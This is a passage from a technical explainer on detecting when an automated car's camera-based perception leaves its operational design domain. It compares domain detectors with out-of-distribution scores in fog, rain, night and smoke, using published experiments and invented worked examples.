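Take a network with three classes and the invented logits 6, 2 and 1 for a pedestrian in clear air. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The highest probability is 403.4/413.5 = 0.976, and the energy is −log 413.5 = −6.02. The table adds two ways in which a harder image might change the logits:

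| Image | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.976 | −6.02 |
| All evidence weaker | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0.976 | −2.02 |
| Classes hard to tell apart | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.576 | −6.55 |

In the second row, every logit has fallen by 4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the highest probability does not change, while the energy rises by 4 and would exceed a threshold of −4. In the third row, the network can hardly tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. The highest probability drops sharply, but the energy is lower than for the clear image, which would make this image seem more normal. Which score works better in fog therefore depends on how fog changes the particular network's logits.

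A pedestrian detector is harder to score because it outputs many boxes, or none, and the monitor has to reduce them to one number. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tried this with the three most relevant detections per image. They degraded everyday photographs from COCO with effects such as blur, noise and compression at five levels of severity, and checked whether the score separated degraded images from clean ones. The best output score, the detector's plain confidence, had an AUROC of 0.53 at the mildest level, where it was almost useless as a warning, and 0.78 at the strongest. Strong degradation can also remove every box, which leaves the monitor with no scores to use.

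### Distances between features

Other scores use the features that the network computes on the way to its output. Let *v* be the list of features for the new image. From the training images, developers compute the mean *m* of these lists and their covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

*s*(*x*) = √((*v* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*v* − *m*))

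It measures how far *v* lies from the mean, in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose one feature measures contrast and has a standard deviation of 1, another measures greenery and has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are uncorrelated. An image with contrast 4 units below average then has a distance of 4, while one with greenery 4 units above average has a distance of only 0.8, because parks and avenues make greenery vary a lot among normal images. Real features seldom have such clear meanings. In the version that became common after 2018, each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix.

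The formula assumes that normal images form a single cloud around the mean. If the training data consist of sunny days and dark nights, the mean may lie in the gap between them, where there are no images at all, and a murky afternoon that falls in this gap will look perfectly normal. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*v* − *v*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *v*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest feature list in the training data, so with *k* = 10 the score is the distance to the tenth-closest training image. The drawback is that the monitor must store the training features and search them for every frame.

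Becker and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score from the feature maps of YOLOv10, a fast object detector. On the degraded COCO photographs, both scores did better than plain confidence at the mildest level of degradation, though still poorly. From the mildest to the strongest level, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.75 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.66 to 0.79 for the nearest-neighbour score.

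An earlier experiment on street images showed that such distances can become less informative as the data become less familiar. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used three segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The researchers computed a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel from the network's 19 class outputs instead of its internal features, and discarded pixels whose distance was too large.

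They measured error by intersection over union (IoU), the area on which prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either of them covers. Risk is one minus IoU. As an example of a safety requirement, they demanded a risk of at most 15% while the monitor kept at least half of the pixels. The network that coped best with unfamiliar data gave these results:

| Test images | IoU without monitor | AUROC of the distance | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
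|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

On the American images, the network made far more mistakes and the distance was worse at identifying them, so the monitor could meet the risk limit only by discarding nearly the whole image. For one of the other networks, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones. The results also somewhat overstate the monitor's performance, because Henriksson and colleagues adapted the range of thresholds to each image, which they concede is infeasible in a moving car.

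The experiment does not separate the data by weather or light. The datasets differ in country, camera position, image format and annotation rules, so a higher score could be due to the camera position. Henriksson and colleagues also suspect that A2D2's finer classes explain some of the apparent errors.

### Models of normal images

A third family of scores comes from a separate model that learns what normal images look like. A reconstruction model compresses an image *x* and then reconstructs it as *r*(*x*). The score is the error ‖*x* − *r*(*x*)‖. The model has learned to reconstruct only images like those in its training data, so the error should be larger on others.

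In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) tested this idea on weather and light. They used Synthia, a collection of computer-generated driving videos that show the same kinds of street under many conditions.

1. They trained a segmentation network on 2,392 images, all of them at dawn.
2. They froze the network and attached a second decoder, which learned to restore the input image from the network's internal features. These contain a third as many numbers as the image. Freezing the network meant that the addition could not harm the segmentation.
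3. They ran the result on 1,775 dawn images from other videos and on 13,921 images of ten other conditions, including fog, rain, night, sunset and winter.

Sämann and Gross expressed the quality of the restored image in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixels. At 20 decibels the typical error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 13 decibels it is about 22%. Most dawn images lay between 18 and 22 decibels and most other images between 13 and 20, so the values for single frames overlapped. When they averaged the values over 50 successive frames, the two groups separated completely.

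The test shows that a reconstruction score can react to ten conditions that the model was not trained on. It also shows how much averaging over frames can help, but averaging delays the result. At the videos' five frames per second, 50 frames take ten seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 222 m. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the delay, but frames taken closer together are more alike, so each adds less new information.

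The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks. The dawn test images yield only about 35 averages of 50 frames. Even if these were independent, zero false alarms in 35 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8%, or about 30 per hour. The normal set was also unrealistically narrow. A network for a real car trains on sun, rain and darkness, so its reconstruction model would have to restore all of them, and the range of normal errors would widen. Each test video shows only one condition, whereas a car driving into a fog bank would at first average clear and foggy frames. The simulated images also lack the dirt, sensor noise and automatic exposure changes that make real images of the same weather differ.

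Sämann and Gross also compared the reconstruction error with the segmentation accuracy. Accuracy was much lower on images from other conditions than on those taken at dawn. Among the images from other conditions, however, better reconstruction went with slightly lower accuracy. The score could therefore separate dawn images from the rest, but it did not rank the rest by how badly the network would segment them.

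A likelihood model is more ambitious. It learns a probability density *p*(*x*) over images, often with a normalizing flow, the reversible network that Halin and colleagues used for weather settings. The score is

*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

so that improbable images count as abnormal. This seems the most natural definition of "out of distribution", but in practice it can fail badly. The most probable image need not resemble anything in the data. Consider a bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 units away, because small deviations in so many dimensions add up. A point at the centre is extremely unusual, and −log *p* rates it as the most normal of all. Smooth, featureless images can play the same part among photographs.

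Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, tested how well generative models detect changes in image quality alone. They trained models on clean photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200, and tested them on versions degraded by noise, blur, weather effects, changed contrast and compression. GLOW, a well-known flow, scored by likelihood, had an average AUROC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 on ImageNet200. A value of 0.36 means that in 64% of pairs the degraded image scored as more normal than the clean one. The likelihood was very sensitive to noise, but GLOW assigned high likelihood to blurred images and images with altered colours.

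An alternative called typicality uses the length of the gradient, ‖∂ log *p*(*x*)/∂*x*‖, which measures how steeply the log-probability changes when the pixels change slightly. In the bell-shaped example it is zero at the centre and about 32 for an ordinary sample, so the two are easy to tell apart. Viviers and colleagues found that typicality has the opposite weakness: it reacts to blur and colour but misses noise. They therefore added the two together, after measuring how far each lies from its own average on normal images:

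*s*(*x*) = |log *p*(*x*) − *μ*₁|/*σ*₁ + |*t*(*x*) − *μ*₂|/*σ*₂

Here *t*(*x*) is the length of the gradient, and each *μ* and *σ* is the corresponding mean and standard deviation on the training images. An image now counts as abnormal if its likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This change alone raised GLOW's AUROC to 0.69 and 0.65. The researchers' own flow, which models only the fine detail of an image given a blurred copy of it, reached 0.75 and 0.72.

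Fog removes contrast and fine detail, much as blur does, so raw likelihood is an especially poor choice for detecting it. But even a detector with the best of these averages would miss many exits from the operating domain or raise many false alarms. The photographs are also at most 64 pixels wide and far simpler than a street scene.

### Fog, night and rain in street images

By 2025, researchers had begun using features from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of images for no single task. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared four of these models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They ran the Cityscapes training images through each model, fitted a density to the features, and used it to score new images. This method combines two of the families above, but computes the likelihood from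 features instead of raw pixels. The monitor doesn't need access to the perception network, which helps a manufacturer that buys its network from a supplier.

For synthetic weather, they tested on street scenes to which other researchers had added fog, rain or lens flare. For real weather they used ACDC, a collection of street images in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They added clear-weather images from ACDC to the normal set, which reduces the risk that the monitor succeeds merely by recognising a different camera. The table gives the share of abnormal images that the monitor wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones, using a normalizing flow and one version of each model:

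| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog, synthetic | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense fog, synthetic | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Rain with drops on the lens, synthetic | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Lens flare, synthetic | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Fog, real | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Night, real | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Rain, real | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Snow, real | 4% | 3% | 28% |

With the right model, an OOD score can react strongly to fog, snow and darkness on real roads, but rain is harder to detect. Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects described in words, flagged all the synthetic rain images but missed about a third of the real ones. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic images show drops on the lens, while the real ones show only rain in the surroundings. A monitor tuned on the synthetic images would have looked perfect on them but missed many real rainy streets.

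The choice of score mattered even more than the choice of model. Keser and colleagues applied seven established scores to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.49 in dense synthetic fog and 0.50 in synthetic rain, which is chance level. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.57 in fog and 0.42 in rain. Of the seven, only GradNorm, which is computed from the network's activations and gradients, did well, with 0.98 in fog and 0.99 in rain. Grounding DINO with a flow had 1.00 on both. Jaziri and colleagues found a similar weakness in the energy score on photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.82 with CIFAR-10 as the normal set, but only 0.51 with the much more varied ImageNet.

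Detecting bad weather did not require broad training. Keser and colleagues fitted a flow to the features of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained only on ImageNet, and obtained an AUROC of 0.93 in dense fog. With CLIP's version of the same network, which had learned from images paired with text, the AUROC was 0.86. The foundation models were better for detecting unfamiliar objects. With Grounding DINO, the monitor wrongly accepted 16% of real street images with small obstacles such as lost cargo and 2% of images with artificial objects pasted in. With the corresponding network trained only on ImageNet, it wrongly accepted 44% and 53%.

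The score therefore covers both covariate and semantic shift, as its designers intended. On images from Indian roads, where both the objects and the surroundings differ from those in Germany, several versions accepted no abnormal images. This is an easy test because the images differ in many ways at once. The Indian images were also used to compare the score with the perception network's actual errors. When the monitor rejected three quarters of these images and kept those most like Cityscapes, the mean IoU of one segmentation network rose from 44% to 49%, so the remaining images were somewhat easier to segment.

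These good results may not carry over to a more varied normal set. Becker and colleagues also fitted flows to features from an ordinary image network and got AUROC values between 0.50 and 0.74 on the degraded COCO photographs. This is probably because the features were weaker and because COCO is so varied, with scenes such as kitchens, beaches and sports fields. A little blur is a small change compared with that variation, whereas the streets in Cityscapes are similar enough for fog to stand out.

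The best model would also be demanding to run on a car's computer. Feature extraction with the larger version of Grounding DINO ran at 16 full-resolution frames per second on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 31 for the CLIP version in the table.

### From one number towards a named condition

A high score from such a monitor could mean fog or a mattress on the road, which call for different responses. Jaziri and colleagues prove that no choice of a single score removes this ambiguity in general. When many different images share the same score, probability can shift among them without changing how often each score occurs. At least two distributions, different from each other and from the training data, therefore produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and no threshold can tell them apart.

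To address this, they propose DISC, which uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) to compute many numbers per image.

1. It adds a known amount of random noise to the image and lets the model remove it.
2. It compares the noisy image with the cleaned one in several ways, including pixel error, similarity of local structure, perceptual similarity, and statistics of texture and frequency.
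3. It repeats this at several noise levels and joins all the results into one long list.
4. A conventional method then uses the list either to detect abnormal images or to sort them into kinds.

Heavy noise removes all but the coarse content, while light noise leaves fine detail that can still be assessed. A semantic change and a change of texture can therefore show up at different noise levels.

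With ImageNet as the normal set, a small network trained on labelled examples sorted the abnormal images by kind with 62% accuracy when it used DISC's list. None of the ten ordinary scores exceeded 24% alone, and all ten together reached 34%. On CIFAR-10, DISC's list was barely better than the combined scores, with both at about 71%. On easy data, several quickly computed scores together seem to carry much of the information that each one loses. Repeated denoising is also slow, and Jaziri and colleagues compare its computing demands with those of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off.

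The kinds in these tests were whole collections of images, such as handwritten digits or butterflies, and manipulations such as mirroring or covering part of the picture. One ImageNet collection of degraded photographs counted as a single kind, and none of the kinds was a weather condition. To get the output "fog", developers would have to supply labelled foggy images. The last step of the method would then be a weather classifier like those in the previous section, but with different features.

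Becker and colleagues come closer to weather by training the features themselves to represent image quality. They take two unrelated clean photographs and apply the same chain of degradations to both, for example blur followed by compression. A small network attached to the detector's features learns to give these two images similar outputs, and to give different outputs to images with different degradations. Since a kitchen and a beach with the same blur must end up close together, the network has to ignore what the picture shows. If *u* is its output for a new image and *m* now stands for the average output for clean images, both scaled to length 1, the score is

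*s*(*x*) = 1 − *u*ᵀ*m*

On the degraded COCO photographs this score had an AUROC of 0.89 at the mildest level and 0.97 at the strongest, far above every method they compared it with. Real weather was harder, as the AUROC values for three driving datasets show:

| Dataset | Weather | Without synthetic weather in training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 0.69 | 0.72 |
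| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The researchers kept only images with strong, visible weather and removed those in which, for example, only the road was wet. An ODD that permits light rain but forbids heavy rain has its boundary among the images they removed. The last column shows that adding synthetic snow, fog and rain to the training raised every value, but this required listing the expected conditions in advance, which OOD detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

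The monitor's final output is still a single distance, which can be the same for a blurred image and a foggy one. Only the direction of *u* distinguishes the types of degradation. When Becker and colleagues plotted *u* for 100 strongly degraded photographs, the points formed clearly separate clusters by type, although the training had used no labels for the types. They suggest that a system could use these clusters to choose a response, such as taking another image or switching to a different network, but they don't report how accurately the type can be identified from a new image. A developer would need labelled images to find out which cluster is fog, and would also need measured visibility to relate the output to an ODD's 300 m limit.

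## Where do a domain verdict and an out-of-distribution score disagree?

A domain detector and an OOD detector can both work perfectly and still give opposite verdicts on the same frame, because they differ in what they compare, return, need and miss:

| | Domain detection | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | The present conditions with the ODD | The image with the training data or other normal images |
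| Returns | A condition, such as "rain" or "visibility 280 m", and whether the ODD permits it | A number, and whether it exceeds a threshold |
| Needs | A written ODD, and a sensor or labelled images for each condition in it | Normal images, with no labels for the conditions |
| Misses | Conditions that nobody listed | Forbidden conditions that are common among the normal images |

### Three sets of images

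The ODD, the training data and the network's abilities are easier to compare if each is treated as a set of images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* does this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD is the set of all images that comply with the specification. The training distribution is the set of images that could have come from the same source as the training data. The *model scope* is the set of images on which the network's output is acceptably correct.

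Retraining the network on the same data changes the model scope but not the other two sets. The model scope is the hardest of the three to determine, because finding its boundary would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image.

Each set has its own kind of monitor. An ODD monitor usually uses sensors other than the camera to check fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify. An OOD monitor rejects images that do not come from the training distribution. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the network is getting the current image wrong, such as a detected object that disappears for one frame.

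The paper calls a monitor an OOD monitor if it reads only the input, and an OMS monitor if it reads the network's internal features or output, because a strange feature value can come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. By this rule, the energy score and the distances between a detector's own features are OMS monitors, although most of the literature calls them OOD detectors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) instead treats OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating a monitor, so the same monitor can be tested both ways. This usage suits the present question better, because the monitor's scores stay the same and only the list of images that should set off an alarm changes.

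Only 7,868 of the runway paper's 12,212 training images (64%) fell inside the ODD, although the paper draws the training distribution entirely inside it, on the grounds that developers normally collect data to represent an ODD they have already specified. The ODD permits only positions within a landing cone, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and at most 4° to either side, with further limits on the angle of descent and the aircraft's attitude. The other 4,344 images show positions that are familiar from the training data but forbidden by the ODD. An OOD monitor fitted to the full dataset would have treated them as normal, so the researchers removed them before training anything.

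### Four cases on the road

A motorway function might have an ODD that permits daylight and tunnels but forbids night and fog. Its developers might have trained the network on a large set of road images, including thousands taken at night.

The car enters an old tunnel with orange lamps. The domain detector accepts the scene because the ODD permits tunnels, but the OOD detector rejects it because only a handful of training images show such light. The rejection may be justified, since the network has had little chance to learn what people look like in orange light, and whoever approved tunnels may have relied on equally few test images.

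After sunset, the domain detector rejects the camera images, but the OOD detector accepts them because the training dataset includes dark roads. Some monitors cannot avoid this. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes one that records which neurons in a layer are on and which are off for every image in the dataset. At run time it accepts any image whose pattern matches a recorded one, so it necessarily accepts every image in the dataset, including those taken at night. Leaving the night images out of training would not always be sensible, because a Level 3 system may have to keep driving for several seconds after leaving its ODD, and the network should work as well as possible during that time, even in conditions for which it has not been approved.

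A road worker in grey overalls stands in front of a grey concrete wall on a clear afternoon. The domain detector accepts the image because the conditions are permitted, and the out-of-distribution detector accepts it because it resembles thousands of images in the training data, but the network misses the worker. Such errors lie inside the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model scope.

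Finally, a stranded driver in a carnival costume waits on the hard shoulder. The network has never processed an image of such a costume but still labels the driver "pedestrian". The OOD detector rejects the frame, and the car starts an unnecessary fallback.

The following table shows how much these cases can matter. It contains 1,000 invented frames, and each detector is perfect at its own task.

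| Frames | Number | Domain detector | OOD detector | Frames with a network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and familiar | 800 | accepts | accepts | 16 |
| Permitted but unfamiliar (orange tunnel, costume) | 60 | accepts | rejects | 12 |
| Forbidden but familiar (night) | 100 | rejects | accepts | 10 |
| Forbidden and unfamiliar (dense fog) | 40 | rejects | rejects | 22 |

The verdicts agree on 840 frames, but 800 of those are ordinary frames that any sensible monitor would accept. The OOD detector catches only 40 of the 140 domain exits, a recall of 29%, and only 40 of its 100 alarms are such exits. A better score or threshold would not help, because the detector already separates familiar from unfamiliar frames without error. Sixteen of the 60 frames with errors pass both detectors.

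### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues make the argument about network errors formally. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's answer for image *x* and *y*(*x*) the correct one. The model scope is

*S*(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)}

A perfect error monitor rejects exactly the images outside the model scope *S*(*f*), while a perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly those outside *I*, the set of in-distribution images. The two behave identically only if *I* = *S*(*f*). But *I* depends only on the task and the training data, while *S*(*f*) also depends on the network. If two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes, *I* can match the model scope of at most one of them.

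The boundary of *I* is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The definition does not specify at which step the photographs stop being in-distribution. If they stop at the first step, a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four correct answers for every error it prevents. If they stop only at the last step, the monitor accepts the photographs from the step before, on which the network gets nearly half the answers wrong.

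In their experiments, they avoided this difficulty by labelling whole collections as in- or out-of-distribution. The normal collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They paired each with nine abnormal sets: three with new kinds of object; three with changes in brightness, sharpness or resolution; and three with adversarial attacks (small changes designed to make a network fail). Testing each pairing with two networks gave 54 scenarios.

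They then simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels, and measured how well its verdicts matched the networks' errors. For new kinds of object, its precision was always 1, because a network cannot correctly label an object whose class is not on its list. Its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors. With altered images and adversarial attacks, recall was even lower, and precision also fell because the networks classified many of the abnormal images correctly.

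Even the 7% figure is optimistic for a car, because recall depends on the share of abnormal images in the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of an unfamiliar object. In a test with 1,000 of each, the perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95%. On a road with 1,000 familiar images for every 10 unfamiliar ones, it catches 10 of 60 errors, or 17%. As unfamiliar objects become rarer, a larger share of the errors occurs on familiar images, which an OOD detector is not supposed to flag.

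Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors, once by how well they recognised abnormal images and once by how well they caught errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which encloses the training features in boxes and rejects anything outside them, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for abnormal images. A developer who relied on a published OOD comparison could therefore pick the wrong monitor for catching errors.

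One remedy is to leave some of the network's training images out of the set that the monitor treats as normal. Monitors usually learn from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies (127 of 50,000 in one case). When Guérin and colleagues left the misclassified images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught slightly more errors, 77% instead of 75%, and its average precision stayed at 0.68.

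### A blurred dog is still a dog

OOD researchers disagree about whether a change in weather should count as out-of-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that it should not, because machine learning is supposed to generalise beyond its training data. In their setting, *full-spectrum detection*, a detector should tolerate changes in appearance and reject only new kinds of object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues adopted this setting in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for about 40 methods. A blurred photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution there because the right label is still "dog", so a detector loses points for rejecting it.

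For ImageNet, the altered images that count as normal include photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather, drawings and other renditions of the same objects, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The abnormal images are the same as in the standard test. The table gives the AUROC for unfamiliar objects that are hard to tell from the normal ones:

| Method | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
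|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| SHE (compares features with typical ones for each class) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| GradNorm | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| MOS (arranges the classes in groups) | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Most methods lost more than 10%, and MOS lost the least. The scores for altered images must have been very poor to lower the averages this much. An AUROC over a mixture of normal images is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If half of the normal images were altered, a drop from 0.76 to 0.61 would mean an AUROC of about 0.46 on the altered half. An altered image of a familiar object would then be rated more abnormal than an image of an unfamiliar object slightly more than half the time.

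A domain detector needs this sensitivity. Fog does not change a pedestrian's class, so a full-spectrum detector should accept a foggy street, but a domain detector whose ODD excludes fog must reject it. GradNorm, which recognised synthetic fog almost perfectly in experiments by Keser and colleagues, is among the methods that perform worse in full-spectrum detection.

The method that Yang and colleagues propose makes the conflict explicit. They assume that the probability of an image's features is the product of one part for content and one for style. They estimate the style part from the means and standard deviations of the features in the network's first layer. Their score is

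log *p*(features) − log *p*(style)

which cancels the style and leaves the content. Weather is largely a matter of style in this sense, and Ouattara and colleagues recognise it by similar statistics. What Yang and colleagues subtract is therefore close to what a domain detector should keep.

One test of the method used a network that reads handwritten digits. Digits from other sources, such as house numbers, counted as normal, and letters counted as abnormal. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.33, and the new score had 0.97. Without the digits from other sources, the softmax AUROC rose to 0.89, and the style part of the new score reached 0.998 on its own. Detectors that react to style therefore do well on older OOD benchmarks, which leave out such inputs, and worse on full-spectrum benchmarks, which count them as normal. Depending on the benchmark, a method called state of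 the art in OOD detection may be one that will probably detect fog or one designed to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and that a monitor that rejects every altered image throws away correct answers. Both are fair points about classification. But in their test, the network's accuracy on images that count as normal falls from 76% to 54% once the altered ones are included, so it must be below 54% on the altered ones alone. Full-spectrum detection accepts all of these images, including the many that the network gets wrong. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore be poor evidence that a car is safe in fog, whether or not its ODD mentions fog.

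*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift as separate tasks that need separate detectors. On ImageNet, a score based on the highest logit detected artificially corrupted photographs with an AUROC of only 0.68, compared with 0.87 for drawings and other renditions.

### When the two questions coincide

Some safety engineers do not separate domain detection from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Hodge and colleagues state that recognising when a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) is the task of OOD detection. Sämann and Gross put "out-of-domain detection" in their paper's title, although their score compares images with a sample taken at dawn.

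Part of the difference comes from how "out-of-distribution" is defined. Hodge and colleagues use the term broadly and relative to a reference. In their traffic-sign example, the Chinese sign is OOD with respect to the ODD, and the rare European one is OOD with respect to the model. In this sense, the term covers every verdict in this section, and OOD detection finds ODD violations by definition. They also point out that a Level 5 vehicle, which by definition can drive everywhere, has an ODD that covers the whole world. It can never leave its domain, so only the limits of its data and network remain to be monitored.

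Cheng and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They acknowledge that engineers often write down only part of a complex system's ODD, and the collected data define the rest implicitly. A domain detector then has no complete specification to check against, and "unlike our data" may be the best available meaning of "outside our domain". But nobody can look up whether the system is permitted to operate at night. They would have to search the data for night images, and finding a few hundred would not show whether the developers intended the system to work at night or forgot to remove the images.

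When a system has a written ODD, an ordinary OOD score can replace the domain detector only if the conditions common in the training data are exactly those the ODD permits. An OOD detector at best detects whether the present conditions are common in the training data. It therefore misses exits from the ODD into conditions that are common in that data, and raises false alarms in permitted conditions that are rare or absent in it.

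An out-of-distribution score can miss an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) even if the training images stop exactly at the domain's limits. If the ODD sets a speed limit of 80 km/h, single images taken at 70 and at 90 km/h may be indistinguishable, in which case no score computed from the image can detect the exit. A minimum visibility of 300 m causes a similar problem. The image hardly changes between 310 m and 290 m, so a score that measures distance from the training images rises only gradually beyond the limit.

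A developer could bring the OOD score closer to a domain verdict by changing which images the monitor treats as normal, much as Guérin and colleagues did with misclassified images. The network trains on everything, but the OOD monitor trains only on images taken inside the ODD. In the invented example, an ideal monitor of this kind would also reject the 100 night frames. It would then catch all 140 forbidden frames, but 60 of its 200 alarms would still be false, because orange tunnels and carnival costumes are permitted but rare. Someone would have to label each training image as permitted or forbidden, and the monitor still wouldn't report which limit the car had crossed. With those labels, the developer could also train an ordinary classifier of conditions.

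### Smoke, and the option "unknown"

The weakness of domain detection is that it can only choose from a fixed list of domains. A camera classifier that can output only "rain", "fog" or "clear" has to label smoke from a burning field as one of the three.

Mistaking the smoke for fog does no harm if the ODD forbids fog, because the car still starts the right fallback. The mistake is dangerous if the classifier answers "clear", or "rain" when the ODD permits rain. Checking for low probabilities may not catch it, because a network can give a wrong label a high probability. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

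The usual solution is to add an "unknown" answer. It can be trained as another class, but this requires finding suitable examples. A related method, Outlier Exposure, adds outside images to the training data and teaches the network to give all the known classes equal probability on them. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC on small photographs from 0.94 to 0.99, but made detection worse on ImageNet and other large collections. There, AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.71 or 0.73 for changes in appearance, depending on the source of the outside images, and from 0.84 to 0.81 or 0.71 for new kinds of object.

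Wang and colleagues attribute the early success mainly to a chance resemblance between the outside images in the small test and the abnormal images used later for testing. For large collections, they found it hard to obtain outside images that reflect the range of possible changes. Weather poses the same difficulty. A developer who collects images of smoke, sandstorms and volcanic ash for the class "unknown" has only added three known conditions. The classifier will probably recognise those, but whether it also recognises a cloud of insects on the lens depends on chance.

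Another way needs no examples of the unknown. The classifier answers "unknown" whenever its highest probability is below a limit. Cheng and colleagues illustrate a refinement, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 3 and a limit of 0.6, it filtered out a large part of the clothes while performance on digits held up. With invented logits for the weather classifier, the effect looks like this:

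| Image | Fog | Rain | Clear | Highest probability | After dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.81 |
| Smoke | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The fog image is still labelled "fog", while the smoke image's score drops below 0.6 and its label becomes "unknown". This works only because the smoke image produced weaker evidence for fog. If its logits were also 8, 2 and 1, no constant or limit could separate the two images. As with any OOD threshold, the developer needs images of smoke to measure how often the classifier labels it "unknown".

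An "unknown" option of this second kind is an OOD detector whose reference is the labelled weather images instead of the perception network's training data. A cow on the motorway in clear air is an unfamiliar object in familiar weather, so the weather classifier should still output "clear". The option therefore needs features that respond to the style of the image and ignore its content, the opposite of what full-spectrum detection requires. Candidates include the features that Becker and colleagues trained to represent image quality and the style statistics of Yang and colleagues.

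A detector can catch some unlisted conditions without identifying them. If the ODD requires 300 m of visibility and the detector estimates visibility from the loss of contrast, smoke that cuts visibility to 200 m violates the limit just as fog does. The formula for fog may not fit smoke exactly, particularly if the smoke is patchy, but a rough estimate is enough when the true value is far below the limit. A rule can also require positive evidence that the air is clear. "Continue only if the probability of clear air is above 0.8" stops the system in smoke that the classifier cannot identify, whereas "stop if the probability of fog is above 0.8" may let it continue.

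How the engineers wrote the ODD matters as much as how they built the detector. If the ODD lists what is permitted, smoke is outside it, and an "unknown" result is a reason to start the fallback. If the ODD permits everything except fog, heavy rain and night, smoke is inside it, and a domain detector that rejected smoke would violate the specification. Listing what is permitted is stricter but causes more needless alarms, because most things missing from any list, such as autumn leaves on the road or the lights of a fairground, are harmless.

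## How is a domain detector tested against known sources of uncertainty?

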